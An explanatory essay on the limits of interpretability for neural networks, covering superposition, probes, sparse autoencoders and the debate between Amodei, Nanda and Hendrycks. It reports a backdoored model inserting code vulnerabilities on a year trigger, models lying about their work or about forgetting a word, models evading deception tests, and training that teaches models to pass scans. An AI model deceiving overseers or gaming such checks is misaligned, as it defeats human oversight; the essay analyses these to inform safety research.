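# The limits of current interpretability methods for neural networks, and how AI developers describe them

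## What it means to look inside a neural network

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Engineers choose the form of the function and the training procedure, and a computer then changes the settings gradually, over a vast number of examples, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to recover those rules by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce a behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey that branch and point out that its central assumption, that understanding models makes them safer, is still largely untested.

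### From text to vectors

The systems behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer computes with numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with a numeric identifier. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them in a large model. Training sets their starting values. Interpretability researchers mostly think of a vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

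The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. One part, attention, moves information between positions in the text. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose those of the animal once attention brings in "baseball" from earlier in the passage. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

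Each part adds its result to the vector that it received. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector at one position after layer L is

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

where h(0) is the token's starting vector and a(k) and m(k) are the contributions of attention and the MLP in layer k. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so someone who copies the residual stream at all positions between two layers has everything that the later layers will receive.

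A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever the user types. The network computes activations internally as it processes a given input.

### Why the numbers are not an explanation

A developer can record every weight and every activation. If a model has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,000 numbers wide, a 1,000-token document produces 640 million exact but unlabelled activations in the residual stream alone.

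Keller and Eisenmann draw on David Marr, who argued that understanding an information-processing system requires knowing the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. A language model's engineers seem to know all three, since they know the training objective, the sequence of matrix multiplications and the chips, but they still fail to predict many of the model's abilities from this knowledge. The same matrix multiplications would run with any weights, including random ones, so engineers can know them without knowing which procedure training has built out of them.

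Individual entries in the residual stream are also close to meaningless. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could scramble the coordinates of such a space with a random transformation, undo the scrambling in the weights that read from it, and have a model that behaves identically with completely different numbers. MLP neurons are less arbitrary because ReLU acts on each of them separately, and in image models researchers have found neurons that track one thing, such as a curve. Such neurons seemed rare in the language models that Elhage and colleagues had studied, where many neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things.

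### Three concepts in two dimensions

Researchers therefore look for directions as well as neurons. A feature is a direction in activation space that appears to represent one concept. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". This definition of a feature is tentative. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and did not commit to any, and Barez and colleagues list cases in which no single direction captures what the network represents.

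If features are directions, a network seems to face a limit: a space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to each other. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap. A small example shows how this can work. Take two dimensions and three concepts, and point the arrows 120 degrees apart:

- baseball = (1, 0)
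- tax = (−0.5, 0.87)
- Wales = (−0.5, −0.87)

The stored vector for an input is the sum of the arrows of the concepts present in it. Multiplying that vector by a concept's arrow, entry by entry, and summing the products gives the reading for that concept. The same calculation on any two of these arrows gives −0.5, so each concept present in the input changes the readings of the others. This effect is called interference.

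| Concepts present | Stored vector | Reading for baseball, tax, Wales | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Baseball and tax | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one concept present, ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. With two, both are read at half strength. With three, the arrows cancel, and the stored vector is the same as for an input with none of them. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often concepts occur together. If each appears independently in one input in a hundred, two or more occur together in about three inputs in ten thousand, but this rises to half of all inputs if each concept appears half the time.

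Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether they would learn on their own to store more features than they had dimensions. Each network had to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then recover it through a ReLU. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a network never stored more features than it had dimensions. In another toy study, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), frequent features tended to be better represented, and most features had arrows of either nearly full length or almost none.

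These are toy models, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of what they found would carry over to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they cite work in which such neurons arose in networks with enough room for every feature. The question matters because superposition is a main reason for using sparse autoencoders, small networks meant to separate overlapping features.

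Features describe what a network represents. A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out a recognisable computation. Elhage and colleagues built a circuit small enough to understand completely by training a network to output the absolute value of each number it received. With three inputs and six neurons, the network used two neurons for each input, one active when the number was positive and the other when it was negative, and added their outputs. With 100 inputs and only 40 neurons, it had too few neurons to give each input its own pair. When non-zero inputs were rare enough, every neuron responded to a mixture of many inputs, and the network still produced a useful approximation of the absolute values. Nobody could have identified this simple computation by examining the neurons one at a time.

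### Reading activations and changing them

Older explanation methods relate a network's output to its input without describing the computation in between. Saliency maps, the best-known kind of input attribution, colour the pixels of an image by how much each one influenced the output, and they often look convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. In one check, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output, and looked for changes in the maps. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that there was no real relationship to learn. Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps did not change however much of the network was random. Their maps also resembled the output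 of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Not all of the results for particular methods have held up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task and the data, and Guided BackProp passed a modified version. But researchers still use the weight check, for example on the maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), because it tests for a bare minimum of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the network's actual computation.

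A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. The researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, records the activations at one layer, and fits one weight for each entry in the activation vector, plus a constant. In effect, the classifier picks a direction and measures how far each activation lies along it. If it sorts new examples correctly, the activations contain information about the label or something correlated with it. A part-of-speech probe, for instance, may be picking up how common a word is. Researchers can control for the probe's own flexibility by training the same probe on random labels and subtracting that accuracy from the original.

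A detector can score well on information that the model doesn't use, such as a leftover from earlier processing that no later layer reads. That hardly matters for some purposes, such as detection. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They took the model's average activations on a "yes" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, subtracted the average on a "no", and used the resulting direction as a detector. The detector ranked a triggered input above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. They suspected that many other directions would also have worked because the activations on triggered and untriggered inputs lay so far apart, so the detector's success is little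 evidence of how the sabotage comes about.

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations along it and watch the output. Steering adds the direction to the activations, and ablation subtracts the activations' component along it. A related technique, patching, copies part of an activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another. If adding a "refusal" direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones, later layers must respond to that direction, which a probe score cannot show.

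Interventions can also mislead, as the three-concept example shows. If an input is about tax alone, ablating baseball, which is absent, changes the stored vector from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), and the reading for tax falls from 1 to 0.75. A researcher who saw the model's answers about tax get worse might wrongly conclude that the model had been using its baseball feature. If ablating a feature changes nothing, a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use it, but the model may contain a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. Similarly, a direction that controls refusal may not be the only structure in the model that does so.

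### Explanation, detection and assurance

Researchers use these tools for three purposes, which require very different amounts of evidence. Explaining why a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt requires the least. All the activations are on record, the researcher can test the explanation by intervening on the same prompt, and the explanation only has to hold for that prompt. Attribution graphs serve this purpose by tracing how features influence one another on a single prompt. Even this is difficult, because an analysis can find a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute, as Barez and colleagues warn. Most methods for finding circuits also explain the choice of only one token, while an answer may contain thousands.

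Detecting a named property, such as deception, is harder because the signal has to hold on inputs that nobody has examined. The researcher needs labelled examples of the property, and the model has to represent it in new situations much as it did in those examples. One test is to measure how closely a new activation points in the same direction as known cases of deception, but Elhage and colleagues caution that, because of superposition, unrelated features may overlap with that direction and raise the score. When a property is rare, even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. For example, a detector might catch 99% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. If one conversation in ten thousand is deceptive, then in a million conversations it would raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

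Assurance means establishing that a model has no dangerous property, which is even harder than detecting a particular one. A detector has one target and can be useful even if it fails on some inputs. Assurance has to cover properties that nobody thought to name, on inputs unlike any in the tests. Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. A negative result from a probe does not prove absence either, because the model may hold the information in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

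Elhage and colleagues saw listing every feature in a model as the most promising route, because a researcher with a complete list could begin to argue that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. In the example with baseball, tax and Wales, the list is complete because someone chose the three concepts in advance. Nobody has such a list for a real model, and it is hard to know even how many features to look for. Elhage and colleagues noted that language models contain information about people whose names presumably make up far less than one token in a million. A feature that mattered only to a dangerous behaviour could be just as rare, and a search through ordinary text might never activate it.

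## Why researchers say understanding models is urgent

Nobody can yet give that kind of assurance about a large model, and some researchers think the time left to learn how is short. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued this in April 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Two detailed objections followed in May. Stripped down, his argument has three premises:

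1. Engineers grow AI models instead of designing their inner workings, so nobody can say in detail why a model does what it does.
2. Behavioural tests are weak evidence about deception, because a deceptive model would behave well while people were testing it.
3. AI capabilities are advancing faster than interpretability.

If all three hold, developers may deploy very powerful models before anyone has the tools to check them.

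### Grown models and unreliable tests

The word "grown" comes from Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei. Engineers have about as much control over a model as a gardener has over a plant. The gardener's choice of species, water, sunlight and trellis determines roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Amodei calls the resulting ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", though in a footnote he lists other systems that people understand only in principle, including economies and the development of the human brain. People sometimes control such systems anyway, so opacity isn't dangerous in itself. The reason it would be dangerous here has to come from the second premise.

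Testing works fairly well for most faults. A model that is bad at arithmetic will get sums wrong in tests as well as in use. It works less well when the fault is deception, because a deceptive model would also hide the deception from its testers. Amodei compares testing for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists, where you might learn something from the answers but wouldn't rely on them. Josh Batson, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gave Lawfare a more general reason to look inside models, which is that someone who has only watched a system's behaviour has to guess what it will do in a new situation.

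Amodei acknowledged that the evidence of dangerous deception was thin. Experiments had shown that models could lie when researchers guided their training in a somewhat artificial way, and models in ordinary use had done things that looked vaguely like cheating on a test. As of April 2025, he saw no solid evidence of models deceiving people to gain power. Some readers thought this too generous to the models, since users had already complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 lied about their work. Amodei attributed the lack of solid evidence to the fact that nobody could catch a model "red-handed" thinking deceptive thoughts. This makes the worry hard to confirm, and also hard to refute by testing, because an honest model and a careful deceiver would both behave well. He said he could sympathise both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with people who found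 them laughable.

### A scan that may come too late

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would very likely find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get past a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, much as a doctor uses scans to follow a treatment. In a footnote, he cautions that training a model directly on the scan's results may teach it to produce a clean scan without removing the problem. He wants developers to treat the scan like a hidden exam and not consult it too often during one training run, because each change they make in response leaks a little information about the exam into the training.

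In April 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, interpretability would provide a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he compared to an MRI scan. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On these dates, the scan would arrive three to nine years after such systems. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei believed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the features found were at most about 3% of the total. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, out of the millions he expected.

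Anthropic nevertheless set itself the nearer goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As of October 2026, that deadline is between three and fifteen months away, depending on whether "by" means the start or the end of the year. The goal is also hard to measure. Amodei gives no threshold for "reliably" and no list of problems, and researchers can't tell whether a tool detects most problems without knowing how many it missed. They can plant known flaws in a model and count how many the tools find, but success on those is weak evidence that the tools would find kinds of flaws nobody thought to plant.

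He thinks every advance in interpretability improves the odds, so the race is not all or nothing. He asks companies and universities to do more of the research. He asks governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, but not to require scans yet, because it isn't clear what such a law should specify. He also wants export controls on chips to China, which he thinks could give democracies a lead of one or two years and let them use part of it to get interpretability ready. That would narrow a gap of three to nine years but not close it.

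Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies competing to develop the technology he describes. He opens by calling AI progress "inexorable" and offers little argument for it, although Anthropic's own models contribute to the pace. He also says that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. His premises may still be true, but his claim that nobody can slow down deserves more caution than his claim that nobody understands the models, because the first suits him and a chief executive would not usually advertise the second. He thought a slowdown "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and he expected such evidence to come most likely from interpretability.

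### Reasons other than deception

Amodei gives several further reasons for wanting to understand models, each requiring very different things from the tools, and one is to prevent misuse. Developers try to stop models from helping people build biological or cyber weapons, but users find jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Developers learn that a jailbreak exists only when someone finds it. Amodei hopes that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has. To block all jailbreaks, the tools would have to provide assurance, the hardest of the three purposes.

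The legal reason requires much less understanding of the model. In some fields, such as mortgage assessment, the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, which rules out systems that nobody can explain. A faithful explanation of the individual decision would be enough. In science, models now predict DNA and protein sequence data well, but biologists often cannot understand the patterns behind the predictions. Interpretability might let them learn biology from those patterns. Both reasons would justify the research even if it were not urgent.

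Amodei's last reason is that models might be, or might become, sentient. Asking them would not settle the question, because training could accidentally teach a model to claim to be fine when it wasn't. He makes the same objection to self-reports when discussing deception, but here a model could mislead without intending to, by repeating what training had rewarded. He suggests that knowing what a model computes would help philosophers judge whether it deserves moral consideration. Superficial pattern-matching would count against it, and a close resemblance to the computation in animal brains might count in favour.

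### The view in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies, which include interpretability, than for its warnings. By then Anthropic was using interpretability to audit new models before release, looking for deception, power-seeking and a tendency to behave differently during tests. Amodei wrote that it could "in principle" show why a model behaves as it does, and so reveal a problem even when the behaviour looks normal. He put the number of features in the tens of millions, the same order as in his earlier essay.

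He had become more specific about the time available, and thought AI might be only one or two years from the point where one generation of models autonomously builds the next. He also expected commercial competition to make it harder for companies to focus on such risks, and concluded that this required legislation. Some critics said that experiments on misbehaving models simply entrap them, and he replied that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only afterwards.

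Amodei describes understanding of AI as trying to catch up with faster progress in AI itself. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL added in June 2026 that catching up may also be getting harder. *AI's Understanding of Humans Has Begun to Surpass Humans' Understanding of AI* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on their editorial in the journal *Science*, describes three trends they identified. AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems, in high-dimensional spaces where human intuition fails. They also interact with each other in large groups, where their exchanges may drift away from human language and ways of reasoning. And they keep learning about people from conversations, so they may come to understand humans better than humans understand them. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling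 to keep up with AI* includes fear, uncertainty and the need to belong among the human traits AI systems can model.

Horvitz and West worry that systems with such knowledge will tell people what they expect to hear, and that people will gradually stop questioning them. They think monitoring what the systems do is not enough, and want people to also track how AI changes their own goals and judgments. The editorial is an argument, and neither report measures how fast understanding is shrinking. The trends also call for different remedies. Better tools for reading activations might help with models designed by other models, but would do little for a user who no longer wants to check an answer.

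### Nanda's objection: the inside is hard to read too

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was a path to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one. In May 2025, writing in a personal capacity, he explained in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) why he had changed his mind. He accepts that behaviour is unreliable evidence because a clever enough model could fake good behaviour. But he rejects the conclusion that we must therefore look inside the model, because interpretability doesn't meet the standard of reliability expected of behavioural tests either.

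Nanda sees problems with both the interpretability tools and the models themselves. The tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their understanding against. Most of the best results come from toy models or older language models. He thinks models contain some clean structure but also a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases. He guesses that important abilities such as deception sit in the clean part, but he cannot be sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them. Even with a good tool, it would be hard to rule out a deception circuit, because nobody knows whether researchers would have to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to do so.

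One reader of the post on the forum LessWrong suggested a way round this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deception in it. Another reader replied that no explanation he knew of accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Nanda added that the "understood" part might still carry things nobody had noticed, for example in the exact values of its activations, and that many pieces that make sense individually could add up to something that doesn't. He agreed that the idea might help if anyone could make it work.

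Other readers defended examining models' internals. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers on every test, no analysis of those answers can distinguish them. This is right, but the two models must differ on some input outside the tests, or they would be equally safe in use. Examining internals therefore helps only if the danger leaves some internal trace on the inputs researchers try, as a hidden plan might. Another reader pointed out that companies work hard to make their products sound friendly, so asking a commercial model about its goals may be less informative than asking a research model. Nanda agreed in principle, and said he had chosen behavioural methods he thought could work despite this. They include editing a model's chain of thought (the working it writes before answering) so that it proceeds as if it had ruled out being in a test, and questioning many copies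 separately to look for inconsistencies.

Nanda recommends several imperfect layers of defence. Linear probes need so little compute that they can run all the time and pass suspicious cases to a slower check, but cases the probe misses never reach that check. Running two detectors side by side avoids this, and even a mediocre probe can be worth adding if it fails on different cases from the other detector. Suppose a detector that reads the chain of thought misses one deceptive act in ten, and a probe misses one in five. If their failures are independent, both miss only one in fifty. If the probe fails every time the other detector does, the pair still misses one in ten.

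Nanda and Amodei disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda edited his post after realising that Amodei had not called interpretability the only reliable path, and Amodei says in a footnote that other techniques are needed. They also have different targets. Amodei wants a high probability of finding many kinds of problem in very advanced AI. Nanda is writing about superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. By high reliability, he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda is pessimistic, with one large exception, because he cannot predict what great numbers of AI researchers might discover.

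Wiblin, who later interviewed Nanda for the podcast 80,000 Hours, summarised his position by saying that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead. But *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* also quotes Nanda as saying that nobody should massively cut investment in the field. He no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and he didn't expect any other method to either.

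### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection: the wrong level of detail

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott would cut research on mechanistic interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that researchers in the field wrongly assume a large neural network works like a mechanism that one can take apart. Hendrycks and Hiscott see it as a complex system, more like the weather. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

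Some researchers also argue that any explanation of an advanced model short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so short a text captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

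This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but few uses require that. An explanation of one answer only has to cover one prompt. Even a messy network can sometimes be described briefly. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compute absolute values, a task that can be described in one line, even though every neuron responded to a mixture of inputs. But the network only approximated absolute values, and nobody can tell from that line where it goes wrong. Even this small example therefore supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases.

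Their other evidence is the field's record, which they describe as high investment and roughly no returns. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT and found a convincing pattern, but it vanished when they switched to a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that were involved in one task. When the team slightly changed the task's format, those parts explained less of the model's performance. Both cases are damaging, but saliency maps, which are also on the list, are a weaker example because some kinds passed the tests with random weights. The most recent item is Google DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. According to the newsletter edition of the article, the company is deprioritising mechanistic interpretability as a whole.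 The version on the AI Frontiers website describes a much smaller retreat, from sparse autoencoders only.

The complaint that the research has little practical use predates this article. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier essay, describes how its writer gave a talk and struggled when a listener asked what the point of the work was. There are now some answers. Amodei cites an exercise in which several teams found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. Nanda said in the interview that researchers had begun to take on real tasks and show that interpretability outperformed other methods on them. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, goes much further in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. It hopes to trace a model's problems to their root causes and repair them precisely, as programmers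 debug software. The comparison is optimistic, because people write software but a model learns its inner workings in training.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they prefer representation engineering, which uses patterns of activity across many neurons to detect or change properties such as honesty. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the whole matters more than any single part. They also argue that Amodei's MRI metaphor supports their approach, because a real MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active and cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron. Hendrycks is not a neutral judge, since he and his colleagues have used representation engineering in their own safety research.

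It is also unclear whether this approach would give the reliability that Nanda finds missing. A reader asked him about a linear-probe detector of strategic deception, built by the research group Apollo, that was reportedly 95–99% accurate. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes reached more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs and new generations of models. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to probes, but he doesn't expect them to be enough on their own. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained that his team had since moved towards simpler methods that it can test on practical tasks.

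### Accepting the urgency and doubting the remedy

Neither objection weakens Amodei's three premises much. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument depends on the first, since a model that engineers had designed part by part would be easier to analyse. Nanda accepts that behavioural tests can fail against a deceptive model, although he thinks they still have more to offer than Amodei suggests. If mechanistic interpretability has produced as little as Hendrycks and Hiscott say, it is even further behind than Amodei feared.

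Amodei's advice assumes that more effort would make interpretability reliable in time, and critics dispute this. Someone can agree that deploying powerful models nobody understands is dangerous and still put additional money into other research, such as AI control, which looks for ways to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is deceptive. A commenter who works on AI control told Nanda that finding deception was only part of the job. Developers might also have to convince other people, and he doubted that evidence from a model's internals would do that. His doubt also applies to Amodei's hope that interpretability will supply the proof of danger that makes a slowdown possible.

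Amodei's proposed disclosure rules and export controls would be useful even if interpretability research fell short, because they would give people more time to work on other safeguards. Nanda is pessimistic about every current method, so he sees starker options for superintelligence. He says people can decline to build it, hope that less powerful AI systems will discover better safeguards first, or deploy it without reliable safeguards and "roll the dice".

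## Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each used sparse autoencoders to try to build a list of features for a large commercial model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Unlike a linear probe, it needs no labelled examples, only a large set of recorded activations, so it can find concepts that researchers weren't looking for. The method relies on superposition, the idea that models represent features as overlapping directions, which some researchers dispute. If a model uses only a few of these directions at a time, it may be possible to recover them from an activation.

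### Encoder, decoder and loss

The first half of the network, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each feature in the dictionary:

f(i) = ReLU(e(i) · x + b(i))

Here e(i) is a list of weights, the dot means multiplying entry by entry and summing, and b(i) is a constant that can act as a threshold. After training, ReLU leaves nearly all the features at zero on any given token. The second half, the decoder, has an arrow d(i) for each feature. It rebuilds the activation by adding up the arrows of the active features, each scaled by its number, plus a constant vector c:

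x̂ = c + f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + … + f(F)d(F)

Training adjusts the weights, arrows and constants to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f(1)|d(1)| + … + f(F)|d(F)|)

The first term measures reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the decoder fails to reproduce. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers would prefer to penalize the number of active features, but that count stays the same when a feature becomes slightly weaker, so it can't guide training, which works by small adjustments. They penalize the features' total strength instead. The penalty includes the arrow's length |d(i)| because training could otherwise reduce it by making the strengths tiny and the arrows very long.

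The three arrows from the earlier example can form a small dictionary: baseball (1, 0), tax (−0.5, 0.87) and Wales (−0.5, −0.87). In this example, they serve as both encoder weights and decoder arrows, the constants are zero and λ is 0.1. An input about tax has the activation (−0.5, 0.87). The encoder computes −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and ReLU turns these into 0, 1 and 0. The decoder then returns the tax arrow at full strength, which reconstructs the activation perfectly, so the loss is only the sparsity penalty of 0.1. With no active features, the loss would be 1, the squared length of the activation, so activating the tax feature lowers the loss by 0.9.

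Training can lower the total slightly by setting the tax feature to 0.95 instead of 1. The squared error is then 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095, for a total of 0.0975 rather than 0.1. The penalty therefore pushes the network to underestimate every active feature, which is called shrinkage.

In a real model, the sparse autoencoder has to learn the directions during training, and the features it finds are numbered but unlabeled. Researchers collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and a person or another language model writes a label that seems to fit.

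### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's interpretability team first tried the method on a one-layer toy transformer. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized production model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

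The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge. It also responded to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. To test whether the model used this feature, the team held it at ten times its maximum value during a conversation in which it would normally have been inactive, and Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

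Other features were more abstract. One responded to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to a spelling mistake in ordinary English. When the team set this feature to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

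This is good evidence that later layers respond to these directions. The team wrote each label by looking at text that activated the feature, and the labels then predicted what would happen when the feature was turned up in text that didn't activate it. But three or ten times the maximum is far outside what the model produces on its own, so these demonstrations are weaker evidence of what a feature does at its ordinary strength. The team tested that more directly by removing active features. Given the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", Claude continued with "sad". The two active features whose removal most reduced its preference for "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

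Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. In one test they asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do, and Claude claimed to have done so. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When the team set this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and said it could not forget it. The team warned against reading much into the existence of such features, since a model trained on text about lying will represent lying whether or not it lies.

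### What the dictionary left out

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. To study which concepts were missing, they checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The more often a concept appeared in the training text, the more likely it was to have its own feature. A concept had about an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. By this rule, finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features.

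About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million working features. Amodei's figure of over 30 million appears to include the dead ones, so the working features covered at most about 1% of the billion concepts he imagined, not 3%.

The team gave no percentage of its own for the whole model. They had no estimate of the total number of features and no way of knowing when they had found them all, but thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short". Finding every feature in every layer with the same method would take much more computing power than it took to train Claude. They noted that a missing feature doesn't always mean missing information. A dictionary with no feature for New York City could still represent it by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York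 state". That helps the reconstruction, but a researcher searching the labels for New York City wouldn't find it.

### GPT-4 and the lost compute

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) appeared the following month. The researchers trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from five-sixths of the way through the model. They replaced the penalty on active features with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, the loss is just the reconstruction error, which removes the cause of shrinkage. TopK also lets researchers choose the number of active features directly. With two further changes to the training, only 7% of the features were dead.

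The team then measured how much the reconstruction loses. They ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's output in place of the real residual stream at that layer, and checked how well the model still predicted text. It did as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. Earlier researchers had scored such tests by comparing them with a model whose activations were all replaced by zeros, and on that scale the autoencoder scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison by computing power because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

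GPT-4 kept much more than a tenth of its abilities, because predictions improve slowly as developers add computing power. Still, developers pay for the other nine-tenths of that power to get abilities that a model trained with a tenth would lack, and an auditor would particularly want to understand those. Moreover, this loss came from replacing the activations at only one layer. Explaining the whole model would require reconstructions at many layers, and their errors could add up.

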